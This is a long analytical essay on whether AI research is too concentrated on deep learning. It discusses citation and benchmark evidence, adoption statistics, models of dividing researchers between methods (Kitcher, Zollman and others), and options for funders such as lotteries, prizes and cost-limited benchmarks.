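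The list of leading papers also changes less in a large field. Chu and Evans compared the order of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They argue that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that authors have to relate their work to those papers to get it published.

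They also used a disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

D = (n<sub>f</sub> − n<sub>b</sub>) / (n<sub>f</sub> + n<sub>b</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>)

Here n<sub>f</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n<sub>b</sub> the number that cite both, and n<sub>k</sub> the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. The share of papers with a positive D fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in those with 100,000. Longer reference lists may explain some of this fall, since an author who cites more works is more likely to cite both a paper and its references.

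Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, since fields usually grow as they age and an old field may have fewer big ideas left to find. But they found that a field's size had an effect beyond that of time, and that even experienced researchers cited the famous papers more as their field grew.

New work can still succeed in a large field, but it has to succeed quickly. Chu and Evans estimated that in a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that reached the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it typically took less than one year. AlexNet and the Transformer could succeed quickly because their advantages were obvious at once. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, gives deep learning as an exception to the slowdown because individual researchers and small laboratories could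 check that it worked. A rival that needs ten years of gradual improvement would be less likely to get noticed.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Fan Huang, 2026) tests whether expert reviewers, a possible alternative to citation counts, recognise papers that go on to redirect research. It covers 36,113 submissions, including rejected ones, to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main deep learning conferences. A program used chains of citations to learn two positions for each paper, one representing the work that led to it and one representing the work that followed. Huang treats a greater distance between the two positions as a sign that the paper redirected research more.

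Reviewers' average scores had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.003), and accepted and rejected papers did equally well on it. By this measure, reviewers overrated fashionable topics such as text-to-video generation, vision Transformers and diffusion models. They underrated quantum machine learning and active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people will label.

That does not show the reviewers were wrong, because redirecting research is not the same as doing good research. The measure ranked an award-winning paper on diffusion models below almost three quarters of the others, because later work stayed close to what the paper had built on. The measure is also correlated with citations. Given one of the most-cited 2% of papers and one other, it ranks the highly cited paper higher 83% of the time.

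Huang also reports that topics grew 7.55 times as much after "topic initiator" papers as after other papers from the same year. But a paper counted as an initiator only if its topic's share of the conference at least doubled, so much of the difference follows from the definition. Comparing papers with similar citation counts reduced the figure to 6.31 but did not solve this problem.

### Why benchmark rankings are better than benchmark scores

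Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, but thousands of teams try their methods on the same public test sets, and some score well by luck. If 1,000 methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about 81.3% on a test of 10,000 images. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked even though researchers broke the rules.

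Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that rankings carry over to new data even when scores do not. In 2019, Ben Recht and others tested well-known image classifiers on a new set of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, but the classifiers' order hardly changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Rankings on its public leaderboards were a good guide to rankings on data the organisers had kept private.

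In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt tried a much bigger change. They built a dataset with as many categories as ImageNet and a similar number of pictures, but the categories were different. A program picked the pictures from the web by their captions, with no human labelling, so many labels were wrong. They then trained six networks from scratch, from AlexNet to a 2022 design called ConvNeXt, with the same amount of tuning for each. The best network got only about 50% right, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but all six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A random ordering would match with a chance of 1 in 720.

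This is good evidence that the progress on ImageNet did not depend on the quirks of one dataset. But all six methods were deep networks designed for ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show whether a kernel method or a probabilistic model would keep its rank on new data.

Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less reliable. Developers train the models on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it.

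Language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are entered. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the benchmark adds up their places, with the lowest total winning. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Then two weak models enter, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A now has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B still has 5, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

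Some recent rankings have been stable anyway. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on secret ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement, of 0.87. If there were no ties, about 280 of the 300 pairs were in the same order.

A ranking can be stable within a benchmark and still be a poor guide to a particular use. *BenchBrowser* (2026) ranked models on only the test questions that seemed relevant to a specific purpose. The new ranking often had little in common with the original benchmark's, and for some tasks the agreement was close to zero or negative. The smaller number of questions did not explain the difference.

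### What a score can show

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test, whose measurements support a conclusion only together with assumptions. Researchers can conclude that a network will do equally well on more pictures from the same source if they assume only that the test pictures are a large random sample and that the network did not train on them. To conclude that the field is getting better at classifying images in general, they also need evidence from other collections of images. ImageNot provides some of this evidence.

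Failures need the same careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every method did badly. Perhaps people's lives are unpredictable, but the data may also have covered too few families or left out important factors. A poor result for deep learning on one dataset can be just as hard to interpret.

Many benchmarks lack this sort of justification. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure, or none at all, and almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

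Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them in detail. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. How a benchmark scored answers also predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than what it was supposed to measure did. In one bias benchmark, models are told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and model rankings on this benchmark resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

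Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. More capable models may do better at both reasoning and knowledge, as good students often do in both mathematics and history. If so, a developer who reports records on ten benchmarks may have one piece of evidence of progress rather than ten.

### Reuse, gaming and missing limits

Researchers also rely on few datasets. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch described an analysis of about 130 research communities. Since 2015, these communities had concentrated their work on fewer and fewer datasets, many of them made for a different task. Datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all use. Koch stressed that the study measured only the risk of distorted results, not actual distortion. The ImageNet experiments suggest that heavy reuse harms rankings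 less than people feared, but such reuse still lets a few institutions influence which problems researchers work on.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found many complaints about gaming and misplaced incentives. Branford and Kraft give two examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its model's score on them. The funding was secret until OpenAI announced the model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

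Replacing test questions regularly makes cheating harder but can cause other problems. Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds on a benchmark that keeps adding examples current models get wrong, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

Even an honest benchmark favours methods that scale if it sets no limit on data or cost. Suppose experts build a model around the few variables they consider important, and it competes with a flexible model that has to discover the useful variables from data. Their error rates might be:

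| Training examples | Expert-built model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 7.5% |

The expert-built model stops improving because its designers left out some variables. A leaderboard that records only the lowest error ranks the flexible model first, even though a hospital with 1,000 patients should choose the expert-built one. Such a leaderboard also leaves out how much money was spent. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on Chollet's ARC puzzles. A comment on *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a paper by Neil Thompson and others, compares judging progress this way to reading only the top of a fraction that has what AI can do on top and what it costs on the bottom.

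A benchmark with no limits on data or spending is still fair to a company that has the data and the money. To serve everyone else, a benchmark could publish the full table of results instead of only the best score, or limit the resources entrants use, as the ARC Prize does by restricting their hardware.

Benchmarks have not always favoured deep learning. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that support vector machines once had better scores. Neural translation existed in 1997, but statistical translation performed better until neural networks had enough data and computing power. Benchmarks favour the leading method, partly because it has had years of tuning that a new method has to match. Deep learning overcame this disadvantage, so leaderboards can delay a better method without keeping it out forever. Lotfi and colleagues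 want some research protected from direct comparison. Their example is a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that another cannot tell from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and it became one of the most cited in machine learning.

### Real-world use

In 2022, before ChatGPT, some people who admired AlphaGo wondered why deep learning had produced so little obvious economic value. They could not buy a good tool for summarising papers or developing a story, and driverless cars were rare. Defenders answered that every smartphone already used deep learning to recognise faces, transcribe speech and translate web pages. Sceptics mostly accepted those examples, but thought deep learning added little to spam filters and recommendation systems that already worked.

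Chatbots now summarise papers and help with stories, and driverless taxis operate in several cities. The complaint was reasonable in 2022, but a researcher who acted on it would have left the field just before its most successful products appeared. Real-world use lags behind research by years, so it is better evidence about past research than about current research.

About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), almost nine in ten of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed said their organisations used AI regularly. The samples are very different, because the Census Bureau's figure covers businesses in general, most of which are small, while more than a third of the McKinsey respondents who gave their organisation's revenue worked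 for one with at least $1 billion a year.

Only 37% of the McKinsey respondents reported that AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited it with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

People may overestimate how much time they save, or save time without producing anything more that their company can sell. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and then lowers its prices, customers benefit even though profits may stay the same. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise untapped gains.

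Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Measuring deep learning's value by lines of code would therefore greatly overestimate it, although a 30% rise in releases is still large.

AI's effect on the whole economy is small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that accompanied it. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Construction adds to GDP whether or not the finished data centre is useful, so these figures mostly measure how much investors expect from AI. GDP also leaves out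 most of the value of free services, such as online translation, which neural networks made much better.

Figures on the use of "AI" can also obscure how much people use deep learning's rivals. In a 2020 Kaggle survey, more than 80% of data scientists said they used linear or logistic regression, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. About 60% used boosted trees, and only about 43% used convolutional networks, a form of deep learning. The survey is old, and a data scientist today may ask a language model to write the code for a regression. But it shows how far everyday practice could differ from research, where deep learning already dominated.

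Solvers are even less visible. Rungta (2022), in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, reported that Amazon's automatic checks of customers' access rules grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Most of those customers have probably never heard of a solver and would not mention one in a survey about AI. The number of calls does not measure their value, but research on solvers has a large practical use that adoption surveys miss.

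### What would one more researcher add?

Citations, benchmark records and revenue measure the results of all of a field's past work. Someone choosing what to work on needs to know the marginal return, which is how much the field's results would increase with one more researcher. This can be low even when the average return, the results per researcher so far, is high, or the reverse.

Suppose we could count useful results, and two fields looked like this:

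| | Deep learning | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Useful results a year | 10,000 | 50 |
| Results per researcher | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extra results from 1% more researchers | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Results added by one more researcher | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose deep learning has 10,000 researchers who produce 10,000 results, and a rival field has 100 researchers who produce 50. Deep learning produces 200 times as many results, and twice as many per researcher. But it is crowded, and many newcomers repeat what others are about to do. Adding 1% more researchers, or 100 people, raises its output by 0.2%, which is 20 results, or 0.2 per newcomer. Adding 1% to the rival field means adding one person, who raises its output by 0.8%, or 0.4 results. The next researcher would therefore add twice as much by joining the rival field, despite its lower output per researcher.

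If results grow in proportion to n<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of researchers, the next researcher adds α times the average number of results per researcher. The example uses an α of 0.2 for deep learning and 0.8 for the rival. If α were 0.5 in both fields, the next researcher would add 0.5 results in deep learning and 0.25 in the rival field, so the field with the better record would also be the better one to join. A small field is therefore not necessarily a good choice, and it may be small because everyone who tried the method got stuck.

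In the late 1990s, neural networks had a worse record than their rivals but better prospects. In 2013, deep learning had both a good record, because it had just won on ImageNet, and good prospects, because few people had yet applied it elsewhere.

The citations that reward researchers can make it harder to notice when a paper added little to the field. If 20 teams are working on the same improvement, a twenty-first may publish first and collect the citations, even though the field would have had the improvement a month later without it.

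Marginal returns are hard to measure, but changes in a field's size give some indication. If the number of deep learning researchers doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 and useful results rose from 10,000 to 11,500, the newcomers would have added an average of 0.15 results each. Even that could be too high, because cheaper computing would have produced some of the extra results without them. A rival field that has stayed at about 100 researchers for ten years offers no such comparison, so any value of α for it would be largely a guess.

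## How should researchers be divided between the leading method and its rivals?

A field usually gains if some researchers work on a method that everyone considers less promising, because the leading method eventually has more researchers than can work on it productively. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of how many people should work on the less promising method, and whether they will. Applied to AI, the models support a small, protected effort on alternatives to deep learning rather than a near-even split.

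### Kitcher's argument

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray photographs, which everyone agreed were more likely to work, or guess and build toy models. Because they were rational, they all used X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. Kitcher also gave a real case from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

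Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two methods. With n people working on method A and m on method B, their chances of success are

A: 0.8(1 − e<sup>−n/20</sup>)  B: 0.3(1 − e<sup>−m/10</sup>)

Method A's chance of success can reach at most 80%, and 20 researchers are enough to achieve about 63% of that maximum. Method B's chance can reach at most 30%, but 10 researchers achieve the same share of its maximum. A researcher working alone would have a better chance with A (3.9%) than with B (2.9%). If everyone therefore picks A, it has a 79% chance of success, and B has no chance because nobody is working on it.

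By then A is so crowded that its last few researchers add almost nothing. Moving 31 people to B lowers A's chance by only two percentage points and gives B a chance of 29%. That is the best division, because one more person would then add about the same to either method. The expected number of successes rises from 0.79 to 1.06. (It can exceed one because both methods may succeed. Kitcher assumed that at most one could, which simplified the algebra.)

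Kitcher then asked what selfish researchers would do. Suppose there is a prize for each success, and everyone who worked on the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 100 people on A, each has a 0.8% chance of a prize, while the first to switch to B would have a 2.9% chance. People keep switching until about 26 work on B, when each person's chance is about 1.1% on either method. The expected number of successes is then within half a percent of the maximum. Kitcher concluded that ambition can sometimes serve a scientific community better than a pure love of truth.

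B attracts 26 researchers instead of 31 because each person who joins a method gets some of the credit that others would have received. With 26 people on B, one more would add more than twice as much to B as to A, but would be no more likely to win a prize by choosing B.

These results move when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Best number on B | Number who choose B for the credit |
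|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 26 |
| Only the first success has any value or earns credit | 23 | 18 |
| A needs more people (20 in its formula becomes 100) | 21 | 47 |
| B starts slowly and needs 20 people to reach 30% | 20 | 0, or 28 once a group of five has moved |
| Both start slowly and need all 100 people | 0 | 0 |

When A needs more people, more than twice as many credit-seekers as the field needs crowd into the quick but less valuable method. When B starts slowly, nobody wants to be the first to move to it, because one person can achieve so little there. Kitcher's remedy for this is a laboratory director, who can move several people at once. If five people moved together, each would have a 0.94% chance of a prize, up from 0.79%, and others would then follow.

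Kitcher's model fits AI only loosely. He treated the number of researchers as fixed and the methods as separate, but AI research has grown enormously and its methods overlap. People who improve proof checkers, for example, also help the language models that use them. Computing power also matters at least as much as the number of researchers. But Kitcher's basic point needs only one assumption, that each extra researcher adds less to the leading method as it becomes crowded.

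### Rewards and what researchers know

Science normally gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this rule as a way of distributing researchers and says it works especially well where a second success would bring society little extra benefit. That condition holds for proving a theorem but less so for AI methods, because a second way to build a good language model could be very valuable if it used a tenth of the electricity.

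The models of Kitcher and Strevens also assume that researchers know how many people are working on each project and what those people can achieve. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when researchers lack this information. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface 35 units across and had them choose between an easier and a harder project. When all of them could see each other's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the better division for a group that size. When they could see only colleagues within 12 units, most chose the easier project. When they could see less than seven units, nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist saw only a few of the people already on the easier project, and so overestimated how much one more would add.

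AI researchers can easily see that deep learning is crowded, although they may not know how many people inside companies are working on the same improvement. They know much less about each method's chance of success. In the simulations, when members of a group of 500 disagreed about how difficult the projects were, up to 12% of the group worked on the wrong one. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that chances of success are anything more than bets, because the theory behind a project is either right or wrong from the start.

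### Why markets may neglect alternatives

Companies do much of the leading AI research, and three economic models suggest that they will favour the dominant method too much. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), Acemoglu argues that markets lead companies to favour technologies that are profitable now, because if a company improves a technology for the distant future, others will probably improve on its work before anyone can sell it. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who developed some of the rival methods, compared his own work to backpropagation, which achieved little for decades. In the interview, quoted by Klinger and colleagues, he said success "might take another couple decades", which is longer than most companies would fund the work.

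In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that competition sends too many researchers to the problems with the highest returns, and sends them too soon. In a 2017 draft, they traced this to the fact that nobody owns an unsolved problem. Anyone can start working on it, and each newcomer takes part of the expected reward from those already there. The same effect kept the credit-seekers in Kitcher's model on A when they would have added more to B.

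Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two other distortions. Firms race for easy discoveries of lower value, like the 47 people who crowded into B when A was slow. They also choose some difficult projects because they can keep more of the value, even if other projects would be worth more to society.

All three models are about research for profit, so they describe AI companies better than universities, where a professor with a permanent job can wait 20 years for a result. Acemoglu treats researchers' differing interests as a partial remedy, because some will work on what fascinates them regardless of the pay. Investors also fund alternatives. They gave about $1 billion each to the new companies of Yann LeCun and David Silver, though most of what these companies plan is still deep learning.

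### The value of temporary disagreement

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger, that a field may drop a good method because of early bad luck. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews his models and those that followed. Scientists in these models choose between methods with unknown success rates, like gamblers choosing between slot machines. They learn about a method only when they or people they know use it, and they always use the one that currently looks best.

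Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. Three clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than half of the 30 patients recover. In that case, all three clinics give up the better treatment and learn nothing more about it. If each clinic sees only its own results, each has a 17% chance of being misled, but the chance that all three give up is only about 0.5%. A clinic that continues can later convince the others.

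Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and for decades most of them studied acid instead, though bacteria turned out to be the main cause of ulcers. Zollman found that communities are more likely to settle on the better method when fewer people share results or when some are stubborn. Communities with both features, however, may take so long to agree that the disagreement does more harm than good.

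*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock and colleagues, 2017) argues that sharing less data helps only with hard problems, where good data are scarce, and that withholding data in those cases is very inefficient. Trying several methods is still valuable, but it is better to publish everything and pay some researchers to continue with the method that looks worse.

AI fits the assumption that people learn about a method mainly by using it, but not the assumption that each method has a fixed success rate. Neural networks were a poor choice for many tasks in the 1990s, and they improved when computers and datasets did. Because methods can improve in this way, some researchers have to keep retesting the losing ones as conditions change, even after a period of disagreement has ended and the field has settled.

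### The case for concentration

In Kitcher's own model, putting every researcher on one method is best when success needs all of them. In the last row of the table, dividing the field equally would cut the expected number of successes from 0.80 to 0.55. A similar argument applies to large language models. If ten laboratories each spend a tenth of the money on a different method, they may all produce systems too small to be useful. Transformers also gain more than older networks as computing power grows.

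But that argument supports concentrating computing power, not necessarily people. A very large training run needs a lot of equipment but relatively few researchers. Thousands of other researchers write papers about small improvements, and many of them could work on something else without delaying the next large model.

Sharing one method also saves effort. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) report in *Should attention be all we need?* that computer vision researchers feel they can now easily read papers on language, because both fields use Transformers. An improvement in one field can quickly reach the other. But Fishman and Hancox-Li warn that a shared method can lead to lock-in and push out other kinds of expertise. They also think machine learning has less reason than physics to expect unity. Physicists look for common laws because all matter consists of the same few particles, while AI researchers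 adopted the Transformer simply because it worked.

The size of the field is a better argument for concentration. A rival method needs enough people to make progress, whatever their share of the field. If the field in the example had 1,000 members, 50 people on B would give it 99% of its best possible chance, so the share on B could fall from 31% to 5% with almost no loss. By this standard, the narrowing of AI research matters much less than it appears to from the percentages.

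This argument works only if the number of dissenters grows or is already large enough. Koch and Peterson found that the number of papers on methods other than deep learning stayed flat after 2013 while AI research grew. Those papers also cover many methods, and if 50 people were split evenly among ten methods, each would have only five. Rivals are useful even if none overtakes deep learning, because deep learning systems can use them as components, as AlphaGo did with tree search.

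Lu and colleagues, among the strongest critics of the narrowing of AI research, concede that concentrating on one method can be efficient, but point out that nobody can yet predict which ideas the next breakthrough will depend on.

### Could AI systems test the neglected ideas?

AI systems can now write and run small experiments, which makes neglected ideas much cheaper to try. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) measures how worthwhile an idea is to pursue by its expected benefit to knowledge minus its expected cost. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of producing a result worth $1 million. If testing it takes a doctoral student six months and costs $40,000, the expected loss is $30,000. If an AI system can test it for $500, the expected gain is $9,500.

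Fishman and Hancox-Li mention a candidate for such a test. In the brain, the branches of a neuron transform incoming signals before the cell adds them up, while an artificial neuron adds first and transforms afterwards. Changing this order would often take a single line of code, yet few researchers have tried it. An AI system could test hundreds of such variations in a week. This is a strong argument against the view that only a large community can keep old ideas alive, and Claude's strong simple baselines for 36 scientific tasks show that AI systems can already make some of these comparisons.

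Cheap tests are also small, so they miss any advantage that appears only at a large scale. A week of tests by an AI system cannot show what ten years of work on a method would produce. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that fast, easy results can make an idea look more worth pursuing than it is.

AI tools may even narrow research if they give everyone the same advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated teams whose projects consist of many yes-or-no decisions, where the value of one choice can depend on others. An AI system that recommended the same best practice to every team helped only if the teams used it in moderation and the decisions it advised on were largely independent of the rest. Otherwise the teams converged too early on a mediocre solution. Choosing at random among several good recommendations did not reliably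 help, but advice fitted to each team's other decisions did. The simulation did not test how today's AI systems behave, but it suggests that researchers should not all rely on the same model to decide what to work on next.

### How uncertain are the experts?

Most AI researchers build on deep learning, but many doubt that today's methods are enough to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas. In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which received 475 responses, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

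That is only limited support for deep learning's rivals, because someone who expects the missing piece to be a new kind of neural network, or a new way of training one, would give the same answer as someone who expects it to be logic. "Unlikely" could also mean a 40% chance or a 2% chance. The survey was done before AI's mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The answers are consistent with what those researchers work on. As in Kitcher's story, people can believe the leading method will probably fall short and still work on it, because their own chances are better there.

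Disagreement about the rivals' prospects may affect how researchers should be divided less than people assume. If B's best possible chance in the original example were 10% instead of 30%, the best number of people on it would fall from 31 to 24, and at 50% it would rise to 35. The number changes so little because A is already so crowded. An optimist and a pessimist about symbolic AI could therefore agree on roughly how many people should work on it, if they agreed that deep learning has more researchers than it can use well.

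### What funders could do

Wu and O'Connor recommend that funding bodies give most of their money to the most promising approach and reserve smaller sums for others. Supporting rival approaches in AI need not be expensive. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, 50 researchers would cost $12.5 million a year, about as much as the training run for GPT-3 in 2020. The grants would have to be long, since a researcher who must show results within two years will choose a safer topic. They should also include enough computing power for a larger test if the early results are good. Otherwise, the field will learn only that the rival works on small problems.

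The division of researchers also depends on how funders set their budgets. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, contrasts the US National Science Foundation, which fixes an amount for each field in advance, with the European Research Council, which divides its money in proportion to applications. If a funder divided its AI budget among methods in proportion to applications, and 95% of applications were for deep learning, deep learning would get 95% of the money. Fixing amounts in advance can protect a small field, but officials have to decide which fields deserve protection, and they may keep funding one that is no longer productive.

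Money alone does not move researchers between methods. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists cannot easily switch, and stresses training. Doctoral students are the easiest to attract because they have not yet specialised, but they also take the largest risk, since if the method fails they will be looking for jobs in a field that uses another one. Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating researchers who accept such risks.

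Businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States, so public money cannot balance the whole field. But it could support a few dozen people on each of several neglected methods, which is nearly all a rival needs in the example.

Wu and O’Connor suggest a lottery where reviewers disagree about which rivals deserve funding. The funder rejects the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accepts a few outstanding ones, and chooses among the rest at random. This stops reviewers from always choosing familiar approaches, but only if they don't reject the unusual proposals in the first round.

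### Prizes, cost limits and reviewing

A prize for solving a task rewards whatever method solves it, often the leading one. Chollet designed his puzzles to encourage new approaches, but systems built on language models now have the best scores. Bryan and Lemus argue more generally that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of the discoveries people could have made instead, which ordinary prizes and patents do not. A prize could target a neglected direction, for example by rewarding the best language program trained on no more text than a child hears. That would draw people to the problem of learning from little data, but a neural network might still win.

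Benchmarks that limit resources can give rivals a better chance, depending on which resources they limit. The ARC Prize limits the hardware on which entries run, but entrants can start from language models that others trained at far greater expense. A limit on running costs therefore does little for a method that has no pretrained model. Limiting practice helps such methods more. AXIOM did well against deep learning when each agent had only 10,000 moves to learn a game. It is probably best to publish separate rankings for pretrained systems and for those that start from nothing, because a user who already has a pretrained model has no reason to ignore it.

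Changes to reviewing would cost least, but they can backfire. Several large AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule in a population of 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about ten times as many papers as the others. The strictest version of the rule raised the five's share of the reviewing from 5% to about a third. Because the simulated reviewers preferred work like their own, the accepted papers clustered around a few established preferences.

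Lu and colleagues set the parameters by hand and present the simulation as an illustration, so it does not show that the rule has narrowed the range of research at any real conference. The rule also helps find reviewers for all those papers, which is a good purpose, and reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. A conference could keep the duty to review but limit how many of each paper's reviewers come from the conference's most prolific authors.
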